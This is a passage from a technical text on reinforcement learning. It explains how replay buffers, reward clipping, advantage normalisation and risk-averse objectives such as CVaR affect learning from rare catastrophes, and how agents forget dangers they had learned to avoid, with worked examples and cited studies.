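At each training step, the program sorts the buffer by headroom and goes through the stored groups in order. It recomputes each group's probabilities with the current model and accepts the group if its drift is below a fixed limit. It stops when it has enough groups or has checked them all, then adds the accepted groups to the fresh ones and makes an ordinary GRPO update. Reusing stored answers takes much less compute than generating new ones because the model only has to score existing text.

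Suppose a token in a failed answer had a probability of 0.9 when the model wrote it and has 0.05 now. Its headroom has dropped from 0.9 to 0.05, and its drift is about 8.4. A group with many tokens like this ranks low and probably fails the drift test as well. Headroom-Drift Replay therefore prioritises failures that the model might easily repeat over ones it has stopped making. This is a sensible use of training time, but it means the buffer does little to preserve what the model learned from older failures. Groups in which every answer failed never enter the buffer, because their advantages are all zero.

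A group's age is much easier to measure than its drift, but it is only a rough guide to drift. In Park and Chang's mathematics experiments, older groups failed the drift test more often, but some of the newest groups also failed, and many groups passed that an age limit of one or two steps would have removed. Of the groups replayed after passing the test, 44% were at least three steps old. Simple replay of the latest groups used only groups from the previous step.

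Even so, the replayed groups were only one to seven steps old, or a few dozen updates at most, while DQN's oldest entries were 250,000 updates old.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over each set of benchmarks. The larger GRPO runs produced 1.5 times as many fresh answers per step.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO, more fresh answers | Replay of latest groups | Headroom-Drift Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
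| Mathematics | 33.6 | 33.4 | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| Questions about images | 39.9 | 40.1 | not reported | 41.4 |
| Answering with a search engine | 32.0 | 32.1 | 35.5 | 35.8 |

In mathematics, simple replay did worse than no replay. On the search tasks, nearly all of the gain came from replay itself, although selection helped more with a larger 7-billion-parameter model (39.6% against 37.4%, one run each). Headroom-Drift Replay also took less time per step there than GRPO with more fresh answers (166 seconds against 197).

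Headroom-Drift Replay's advantage in mathematics is in average accuracy. When scored on the best of 32 attempts at each problem, it got 55.7%, while two more elaborate replay methods, ExGRPO and BAPO, got about 59%. Most stored groups were never replayed, and a small number accounted for most of the replay.

### Does on-policy training forget less?

Although policy-gradient methods throw away their data, the evidence on language models mostly suggests that they cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers.

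In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with GRPO and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then gave the language models six tests of unrelated abilities, such as common sense and programming. GRPO left these abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them as it improved the new skill, most severely when that skill was mathematics.

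What predicted the loss was how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average of log [ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ] over answers y from the original model π₀

In a small image-recognition experiment, this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the parameter change was a much weaker predictor, accounting for at most 58% of the variation in the image experiment. A small parameter change can therefore cause more forgetting than a large one.

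On-policy training keeps the divergence small because the model learns only from answers it already had some chance of writing. It shifts probability among those answers, whereas a fixed set of examples can pull it toward answers it would never have given. Data from another source can also keep the divergence small. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels that required the least change from the original model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

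They also trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot roughly as little as with GRPO. A model trained with an offline method that did learn from wrong answers, written by another model, forgot roughly as much as with supervised fine-tuning. Learning from failures is therefore not what protects old skills here.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) reached a similar result with models of up to 8 billion parameters from two families. They trained each model on one task and measured the gain on that task and the average drop on other tasks, which included mathematics and two sets of safety tests. These are the results for the larger models, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

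| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
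| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The penalty that GRPO often includes for moving away from the original model doesn't seem to explain the difference. Removing it changed little, except for the Llama models on instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE also forgot little in most cases, though they learned less. The best explanation was again on-policy data, but the data didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model had written once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent.

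The two papers disagree on whether KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that it did not always do so in their experiments. They explain the effect by the direction of the divergence. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning minimises a divergence averaged over the target's answers, while reinforcement learning minimises one averaged over the model's own answers. In a toy model with separate peaks for old knowledge and the new task, supervised fine-tuning moved probability from the old peak to cover the new one, while reinforcement learning mostly moved the new peak into place. When the model started with only one peak, however, supervised fine-tuning caused slightly less forgetting, so the explanation depends on the starting model.

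Neither paper settles the question for agents with replay buffers. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test off-policy learners that gather their own experience, such as CLEAR, which mixes old experience with new to reduce forgetting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the earlier results were too optimistic. Some of the tests are years older than the models, which may have seen similar questions before. The researchers built a sequence of five recent tasks for models that read both images and text, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. A model with 4 billion parameters learned them one after another. The table gives the model's average accuracy in percent, first when each task was tested just after training on it, then when all five were tested at the end. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

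| Method | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Over five tasks in a row, GRPO lost about 11 points and supervised fine-tuning about 22. Reinforcement learning still forgot less, but the loss was not negligible. GRPO also weakened skills from before the training, as the model's average on a set of general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%.

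GRPO's optional penalty compares the new and old policies on questions from the current task. Luo and colleagues point out that forgetting happens on questions from earlier tasks, so the two policies need to stay close on those. They prove that the loss on an old task can't exceed a limit that depends on the KL divergence between the policies on that task. Measuring this divergence directly would require keeping the old questions, so Continual Policy Optimization, or CPO, uses a substitute. After each task, it adds the parameters that moved most to a protected list, then penalises changes to them during later tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters barely helped (56.2% at the end), which suggests that the list picks out parameters that matter for old skills.

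All three studies measure retained skills by counting correct answers. None checks whether a particular mistake that training had eliminated comes back. A rare, serious mistake could return while average accuracy stayed about the same, because a few questions hardly affect the average. A model could also keep every skill without any record that it once lacked them.

CPO keeps a copy of the parameters from the end of the previous task and a list of the parameters that moved most in any earlier task. The list contains only positions in the network, so it is the same whether a parameter moved because the model took a wrong turn in the navigation task or a right one.

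## Why rare catastrophes carry little weight in gradient updates

Early in training the office robot falls down the stairs often, so it has many chances to learn from the −100. A catastrophe is harder to learn from because it is so harmful that a good policy would almost never risk it, and so rare that an agent can train for a long time without encountering one. In a real training program, ordinary experience can outweigh such events, because the program learns from small samples and often shrinks extreme values before using them. The mathematical expected return still includes the full penalty, weighted by its probability.

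Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The risky one pays 0.6, except that once in 10,000 tries it costs 5,000. Its true average is

0.9999 × 0.6 − 0.0001 × 5,000 ≈ 0.10

so the safe action is five times as good, although the risky one pays more on 9,999 tries out of 10,000.

### Probability times cost

The expected return weights each outcome by its probability. The disaster therefore lowers the average value of a risky try by 0.5, five times the 0.1 that the risky action gains on an ordinary try. A disaster ten times rarer, with ten times the loss, would lower the average by the same amount. The policy gradient is the gradient of the expected return, so it weights outcomes the same way.

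In this example, the risky action is worse on average only if the penalty exceeds about 1,000. If the designers had set the penalty at 500, the risky action would be better on average, and an agent that kept choosing it would be doing what they asked.

Suppose the agent now learns by policy gradient. As with the robot at the stairs, a single parameter z sets the probability of the risky action, which starts at 50%. A batch contains 500 safe tries and 500 risky ones, and the baseline is the batch's average reward. The "push" below is the batch's total effect on z before scaling by the step size. At 50%, it equals the sum of the risky tries' advantages.

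In a batch without a disaster, the average reward is 0.55. Each risky try has an advantage of +0.05, and the batch's total push is +25, toward the risky action. One disaster lowers the average reward to −4.45 and changes the push to about −2,475, away from the risky action. Averaged over all possible batches, the push is −100, which is in the correct direction.

If a risky action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that a batch of 500 tries includes no disaster is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. About 19 in 20 batches therefore push the agent wrongly toward the risky action, and the remaining batch has to offset them all. It will if the step size is small enough, but with a large step size the policy may drift far toward the risky action and then swing back abruptly.

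Rarity makes this worse even when probability times penalty stays the same. An outcome with probability P and penalty C lowers the average by PC but adds roughly PC² to the variance. The risky action has a variance of about 2,500, or a standard deviation of about 50, while the agent has to detect a difference of only 0.4. The agent needs about 62,500 risky tries, including about six disasters, for that difference to be twice the standard error.

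*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes the same argument about self-driving cars. Near misses and crashes carry most of the information about safety, but nearly all driving data contain neither, so the gradient estimate has a large variance. Even measuring a rare failure takes a lot of data. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot policy that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

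### Clipping the reward

Small samples make the agent's estimates noisy, but they are still right on average. Clipping removes that guarantee. With the usual Atari limits of −1 and 1, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, also used, 0.5 and 0.6 stay the same and −5,000 becomes −1. The risky action's average becomes

0.9999 × 0.6 − 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 0.5998

and the agent correctly learns to prefer it, given the rewards it sees. More data will not help, because the cost is no longer in the data.

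A looser limit may not help either. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) capped the largest penalty at −100, out of concern that large rewards could slow training. In the example, a cap of −100 would give the risky action an average of 0.59, still above the safe action's 0.5. The safe action would have the higher average only if the cap were below about −1,000.

Schaul and colleagues also clipped the error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. This does the same damage even if the program leaves the reward alone. A disaster can then pull the estimate down by no more than an error of 1 would. The estimate settles where the pulls balance:

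0.9999 × (0.6 − Q) = 0.0001 × 1

This gives Q ≈ 0.5999. A designer who removed reward clipping so that the agent received the full penalty would also have to check the error.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many PPO programs normalise advantages over a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ, as GRPO does over a group. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this is done because very large advantages make updates too aggressive and very small ones make updates vanish. It adds that dividing by σ changes the direction of the exact gradient but often improves training.

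In the example, a batch without a disaster has half its rewards at 0.5 and half at 0.6, so σ is 0.05. Dividing by σ raises each risky try's advantage from +0.05 to +1 and the total push from +25 to +500. A single disaster raises σ to about 158, so the same division shrinks the disaster's own advantage from about −4,996 to −31.6. The other 499 risky tries get +0.03 each, because the disaster pulls the average far below their rewards. The total push is then about −16.

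The average push across all batches is now about +475, which favours the risky action. The table also shows the effects of reward clipping and of dividing by a long-run standard deviation instead of the batch's own.

| What the program does with the rewards | Push in a clean batch | Push with one disaster | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the mean | +25 | −2,475 | −100 |
| Clips at −1, then subtracts the mean | +25 | +24 | +25 |
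| Subtracts the mean, divides by the batch's σ | +500 | −16 | +475 |
| Subtracts the mean, divides by the long-run σ | +0.7 | −70 | −2.8 |

Would a larger penalty fix this? It can't, because normalised advantages have an upper limit. In a batch of N, they add up to zero and their squares add up to N. If one of them is a, the others add up to −a, and their squares add up to at least a²/(N − 1). Therefore

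a² + a²/(N − 1) ≤ N, which gives |a| ≤ √(N − 1)

For a batch of 1,000, the limit is 31.6, and the disaster is already close to it. Raising its penalty from 5,000 to 5 million would change the push in that batch only from −15.7 to −15.8.

GRPO's groups are much smaller. With eight answers, the limit is √7, or about 2.6. Some programs use the slightly larger sample standard deviation, and *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a single reward above seven equal ones then gets an advantage of 2.47, however small the gap. By symmetry, a single reward below seven equal ones gets −2.47, no matter how much lower it is. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards.

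N depends on which rewards the code pools. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a GRPO program for agents that pools the rewards from every step in a group of runs, up to 200 values. The program produced advantages between 5 and 9 in size, which would be impossible if it had pooled only one total reward from each of the few runs.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove the same limit in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, and point out that as one reward becomes more extreme, the differences between the other answers' advantages vanish. In a group of eight answers with one disaster, the other seven all get an advantage of about +0.38, whether they were excellent or mediocre. Their method restores those differences by compressing extreme rewards before computing the standard deviation. This works well if the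 extreme value is an error in the reward, but if it reflects a real catastrophe, compressing it discards information about how severe the catastrophe was, as clipping does.

*SocialRL* (2026) proves that, under some conditions on the rewards, larger batches reduce the bias from normalisation in proportion to 1/N, where N is the batch size. With an infinitely large batch, the division rescales the gradient without changing its direction. In the example, though, the average update discourages the risky action only when a batch has a little over 100,000 tries, enough for about five disasters.

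Another option is to estimate σ from many batches. *Muesli* (2021), a policy-learning method tested on Atari games, does this with a moving average so that it can work with small batches. The long-run σ in the example is about 35, and dividing every batch by the same number keeps the average push negative. But disasters occur in only about one batch in twenty, so the moving average has to decay slowly. If it fades within a few batches, σ falls back toward 0.05 between disasters and the problem returns.

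### What normalisation does to language models

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) ran the closest experimental parallel to the example. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose the answer is yes 80% of the time. A prediction of 99% scores slightly better than 80% when the answer is yes (−0.01 against −0.22) and much worse when it is no (−4.6 against −1.6). On average, the 80% prediction scores better (−0.50 against −0.93). Overconfidence is therefore a mild version of the risky action in the example, since it usually gains a little and occasionally loses much more.

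In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO learned to make the most extreme prediction available in every category. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation and 0.002 without it. PPO did about as well as the version without the division. A language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the results of real gene-editing experiments, showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

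Bereket and Leskovec attribute the overconfidence to dividing by the standard deviation. Once the model leans toward yes, the scores of its predictions vary more when the answer is no. Dividing by the larger standard deviation in those groups shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The models' accuracy on the yes-or-no question was nearly the same with and without the division, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. These outcomes were not rare, and the penalty for a single error never exceeded 4.6, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but not its effect on catastrophes.

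*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the division speeds up convergence by adapting the step size to each question. In Ge's experiments, it helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference for one with 7 billion. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division matters little when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but removing it improves results when rewards are finely graded and noisy.

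Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards hides how far apart graded rewards are, just as it hides the size of a disaster. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which can look alike after the division. In a diagnostic run, the version without the division improved faster as training went on. However, removing the division makes the gradient noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

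With pass-or-fail rewards, the division can actually strengthen the lesson from a rare failure. Let p be the share of correct answers in a group. As *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) derives, a wrong answer then has an advantage of

−√( p / (1 − p) )

which grows as failures become rarer. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a question's gradient in very large groups is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) without it. If one answer in 10,000 fails, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the division makes the lesson 100 times stronger.

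Real groups are too small to get most of this benefit. With eight answers, 99.9% of groups contain no failure, so they produce no update. In the rare group that has one, dividing by the standard deviation only triples the failure's advantage, from −0.875 to −2.65. A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't record how severe a failure is, so an answer with a wrong digit and one that deletes a customer's database both score 0.

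### The better the agent obeys, the weaker the reminder

So far the agent has taken the risky action half the time. As it learns to avoid it, the gradient that keeps it away gets weaker. Most policies that choose among a fixed set of actions are softmax policies, which give each action a score z and turn the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b)

The gradient of the expected return with respect to one action's score is

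π(a) × [ q(a) − v ]

where q(a) is the action's value and v is the policy's average return. The action's own probability multiplies everything else. In the example, the average push per batch of 1,000 tries changes like this:

| Probability of the risky action | Batches per disaster, on average | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | −100 |
| 1% | 1,000 | −4 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | −0.4 |

A disaster still produces a strong push when it occurs. At a probability of 1%, the push is about −4,950, twice as strong as at 50%. But disasters are then fifty times less frequent, and between them nearly every batch pushes slightly in the opposite direction, by about +1.

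A weak gradient is appropriate for maximizing expected return, because an agent that almost never takes the risk loses almost nothing by it. It becomes a problem when something else raises the risky action's score. In a neural network, training on unrelated tasks can do this through shared parameters, and when the action's probability is only 0.1%, the gradient does little to lower the score again.

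### Replaying surprising transitions

An agent with a replay buffer need not wait for the next disaster, because it can train on the last one again. In Schaul and colleagues' prioritised replay, which Rainbow also uses, each entry i has a priority based on its latest error δᵢ, and the program draws it with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling, and setting it to 0 makes sampling uniform. The small constant ε gives every transition some chance of being sampled. New transitions get the highest priority so far, so the agent replays each one at least once. In the Atari tests, a DQN with prioritised replay beat one with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

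For the robot at the stairs, prioritised replay largely solves the problem of getting a first update from the fall. With uniform sampling, Monday's fall had a 50% chance of going unused for a day. With prioritised replay, the program would draw it soon and repeatedly, because the current estimate is −5 and the fall scores −100, an error of 95 in size.

Once the network learns the value, the entry's error drops to nearly zero, and so does its priority. The program recomputes an entry's error only when it draws that entry, so if later training raises the value of "forward" again, the stored error stays near zero until the next draw. Schaul and colleagues warn that an entry with a low error may not be drawn again for a long time, and a buffer that overwrites its oldest entries will probably delete it first. Prioritised replay therefore favours what the network has yet to learn and does little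 to keep it from forgetting the rest.

The worked example behaves differently because its disaster is random. Even an agent that knows the risky action's true value of 0.10 makes an error of about 5,000 when the disaster strikes, so the priority never falls. Drawing the disaster so often would make the agent far too pessimistic. To correct for this, the program multiplies each update by a weight

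wᵢ = ( 1 / (N × P(i)) )^β

where N is the number of entries. With Schaul and colleagues' α of 0.6 and no correction (β = 0), the estimate for the risky action would settle at about −15. With their starting value for β, 0.4, it would settle at about −5, and with full correction (β = 1) at the true 0.10. They raise β to 1 over the course of training, on the grounds that bias matters most near the end.

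The same arithmetic that makes the agent too pessimistic about a catastrophe, which may do little harm, would also make it too optimistic about a rare large reward. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by error is sensitive to random rewards. Their Atari programs also kept the clipping of rewards and errors, which would have reduced the disaster to an error of 1. Nor can any method of sampling from a buffer select a disaster that has not happened yet.

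### Making disasters more frequent in a simulator

When an agent trains in a simulator, the designers can make the disaster happen more often and then correct for the higher frequency. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) does this for events that occur independently of the agent's actions, such as a gust of wind or a broken network link. The disaster in the example could be a gust that comes once in 10,000 tries and harms only an agent that has taken the risky action.

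Write ε for the true chance of the event and ε̂ for its chance in the simulator. The program multiplies what it learns from each step by an importance weight:

ε / ε̂ if the event happened

(1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) if it did not

Frank and colleagues' method adjusts ε̂ during training until the event occurs in proportion to its share of the total value. In the example, the disaster contributes −0.5 and the ordinary tries contribute +0.6, so the simulator should produce the gust in 0.5 / 1.1, or about 45%, of risky tries. Each disaster then counts as −1.1 and each ordinary try as +1.1. The average is still 0.10, but the standard deviation drops from 50 to about 1.1. The agent now needs about 30 risky tries, instead of 62,500, to establish that the safe action is better.

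Frank and colleagues tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. Their program learned to make links fail about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while the estimate from ordinary sampling fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. The method requires the true probability of the event, and in this test it only evaluated a fixed policy.

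*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the idea to learning the policy itself. It adjusts the simulator's settings during learning to reduce the variance of the policy gradient, so nobody has to specify in advance which events matter. One test used a version of a classic task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 1% of runs, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary policy gradient improved only on the normal runs, which made up most of its data but hardly affected its expected return. OFFER learned to make the rare event occur in about 80% of runs and to handle it. It learned the normal runs more slowly, but its gains on the rare event outweighed this.

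OFFER also had to handle the scale of the penalties, because a step size that suits ordinary runs is far too large for a run with penalties 1,000 times higher. Ciosek and Whiteson gave each parameter its own step size, based on an average over all the runs so far. They did not normalise each batch because that would have removed the difference in scale between ordinary runs and catastrophic ones.

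All this depends on a simulator that can produce the disaster. If its designers never thought of wet floors, no setting will make the robot slip on one. The correction also works much less well when the data are unusual because the agent acted differently rather than because the weather was different. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller takes over when a robot gets into an unsafe state. Weighting the controller's actions so that the learner could treat them as its own reduced the effective sample size to at most 0.5% of the recovery steps. The variance of the gradient was up to 8 trillion times what it was when those steps were left out.

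For language models, the random events are mostly the model's own word choices, rather than outside conditions, such as weather, that a simulator could adjust. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a second model to produce the rare output more often, then correct for this with importance weights. In their most easily checked settings, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. This method estimates how likely a failure is but does not train the model to avoid it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) does so by sampling low-reward outputs more often, which gives the model more updates from its rare failures.

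### Training on the worst outcomes

The remedies above keep the expected return as the goal. A designer can also change the goal so that bad outcomes count for more. The most common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = average of G, given that G is among the worst α of returns

With α at 5%, the safe action has a CVaR of 0.5. The worst 5% of the risky action's outcomes include all the disasters and average about −9.4. The two actions therefore differ by about 9.9 in CVaR, compared with 0.4 in expected return.

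*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard policy gradient for this goal. It finds the return q that marks off the worst fraction α of a batch, then updates only on runs at or below q, each weighted by its return minus q. In a batch of the example without a disaster, the lowest rewards are all safe tries at 0.5, so q is 0.5, every weight is zero, and the batch has no effect. In a batch with one disaster, the push is about −2,500 before the usual averaging. CVaR therefore removes the misleading pushes from nineteen batches out of twenty, but the agent learns nothing from those batches.

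This waste is general. With α at 5% and 400 runs per batch, the program learns from 20 runs and ignores the rest. Greenberg and colleagues identify a more serious fault, which they call blindness to success. In one of their mazes, a short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard may demand a large payment, and a longer path avoids it. The longer path gives the best CVaR. During training, the agent took it in up to half of the runs, but those runs were never among the worst 5%, so the program never learned from them. In most updates, all the worst runs had failed to reach the goal and had the same return of −32, so the gradient was zero and a larger batch would not have helped.

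Their method, CeSoR, starts with α at 100%, so that early training includes the successes, and lowers it gradually. It also makes dangerous conditions more frequent, much as OFFER does. The agent needed both changes to learn the long path through the maze. It still failed to learn from successes when α did not change gradually, and it learned the short path when dangerous conditions were not made more frequent.

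In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard on 0.2% of its moves. CeSoR kept a longer distance from the car and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with the ordinary policy gradient, which ignores risk. It reduced losses in the worst 1% of runs by 28%, while the standard CVaR method did worse on that measure than the ordinary policy gradient. CeSoR still needs some control over the training conditions, which is also the main limit of rare-event sampling.

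*Return Capping* (2025) addresses the waste without that control. It keeps every run but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. This is the reverse of reward clipping, because it limits the successes and leaves the disasters at full size. With a cap of 0.5 in the example, the risky action loses its advantage on ordinary tries, but its −5,000 is unchanged. The method clearly beat standard CVaR policy gradients in several environments, though in some of them the result depended heavily on the minimum allowed cap.

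*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to language models, training a single model that can act at different levels of risk. Its CVaR gradient did better in most cases than an earlier method that selects the worst answers for training.

All of these objectives still need at least one disaster in the data. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) avoids this by splitting the policy into a part that learns to drive well and a part that enforces hard safety constraints, which training cannot change. The car doesn't have to crash to learn to avoid crashing, but its designers have to know beforehand which situations are dangerous and write the constraints correctly.

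## How an agent forgets a catastrophe it had learned to avoid

Once an agent has learned from enough disasters to avoid them, its training data no longer include new ones. Lipton and colleagues described in a 2016 paper how the agent can then forget the danger. The network keeps changing as it trains on ordinary experience, which has no examples to keep its estimate of the dangerous action's value low. Eventually the estimate rises enough that the agent tries the action again. The disaster recurs, the agent relearns to avoid it from the new examples, and the cycle repeats. They called this the Sisyphean curse, after the king in Greek myth who must forever push a boulder uphill and watch it roll back down.

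A table of values does not have this problem. Its entries share no parameters, so a year of training on corridors does not change the value of "forward" beside the stairs. If a random move sends the office robot down the stairs, that value drops further.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues invented a game, Adventure Seeker, to show the cycle in a very simple setting. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is a single number s between 0 and 1, the player's position, and each run starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. The two actions are left (a = −1) and right (a = +1):

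s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for each turn is s, the player's position on the hill, so the player gets more reward higher up. But a player who goes past 1 or below 0 falls off, and the run ends.

The best policy is to move right until some point near the top and left beyond it. Falling carries no separate penalty, but the player loses the rewards that would have followed. For example, if γ is 0.99, staying around 0.9 is worth about 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, while a step over the edge earns about 1 and then nothing. Near the edge, the network therefore has to give "left" a value of about 90 and "right" a value of about 1, although "right" is the better action almost everywhere else.

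A small DQN quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edges. With further training, it collapsed to always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 moves. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward, which increases to the right until the edge. Once the buffer no longer contains any falls, all the remaining examples fit a value that keeps rising to the right, and a network that fits them smoothly is likely to extend that rise past the edge.

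The DQN showed a similar pattern on Cart-Pole, a standard test problem. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. It can fail in four ways, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the track. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled at a constant failure rate.

Random exploration probably doesn't explain the repeated failures in Adventure Seeker, as it does Q-learning's falls at the cliff. Agents with the remedy described below also made random moves, and all of them stopped falling within 14 runs.

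### Why a larger buffer only delays the problem

An agent that avoids a disaster for long enough ends up with no examples of it in its buffer. Lipton and colleagues argue that keeping every experience would not solve the problem, because disasters would become an ever smaller share of the experiences the agent samples.

Suppose the office robot falls 100 times in its first 100,000 steps and never again. The program draws 32 entries per update, as before.

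| Steps so far | Falls as a share of a one-million-step buffer | Falls as a share of a complete record | Updates per fall drawn from the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 31 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 313 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0.001% | 3,125 |
| 100 million | 0 | 0.0001% | 31,250 |

With the complete record, the falls never disappear. At DQN's usual eight draws per step, each tenfold increase in experience adds about 1,800 more draws of a fall, but spreads them over ten times as many updates as the previous increase did. Whether that is enough to keep the agent avoiding falls depends on how much the network changes between those draws. Lipton and colleagues argue that it eventually won't be, but report no experiment with a complete record.

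### How fast the policy changes

A deep network's preferred actions change much faster than most researchers expected. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared networks before and after a single update and counted the states in which the highest-valued action had changed. On 15 Atari games, a variant of DQN changed its preferred action in about 9% of states per update, and a larger agent called R2D2 did so in about 6%. Over a long training run of 10 million updates, the preferred action in the average state changes roughly a million times. Schaul and colleagues had also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000 updates, while the measured number was about one.

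In Pong, each update still changed the agent's preferred action in about 5% of states after its play had stopped improving. This churn was about as high when the agent trained on a fixed set of data, so new experience is not the main cause. Replacing the deep network with a linear function reduced it sharply. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn needs both a network in which each update can affect every state and a very noisy learning process.

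If they are right, an agent might lose a lesson because its updates are noisy, without ever seeing a misleading example. But most churn is harmless, since many actions in Atari games are about equally good. Churn was also lower where the best action's value was far above the second best's. That gap should be very large when an agent has just learned to avoid a catastrophe, so churn is unlikely to reverse the preference until something else has narrowed the gap. The study did not measure catastrophes, and it sampled its states from the replay buffer, which would contain few states near a disaster that the agent had long avoided.

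Suppressing churn also has a drawback, because churn makes the agent try different actions. In many games the agent did well without deliberate random moves, but when the researchers also removed most of the churn from its behaviour, performance often collapsed.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence that continued training causes relapses. The researchers treated moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong as a catastrophe, and set a penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode. They trained the agent with A3C, a policy-gradient method with no replay buffer. After the agent had mastered the game, it still tried to move the paddle into that area about once in 100 episodes.

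To find out why, they switched learning off and, separately, made the agent always take its most probable action instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities. The table gives attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts stopped completely when learning and randomness were turned off. The frozen policy had learned to avoid the catastrophe, but further training kept disrupting that behavior. During continued training, the probability of a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten.

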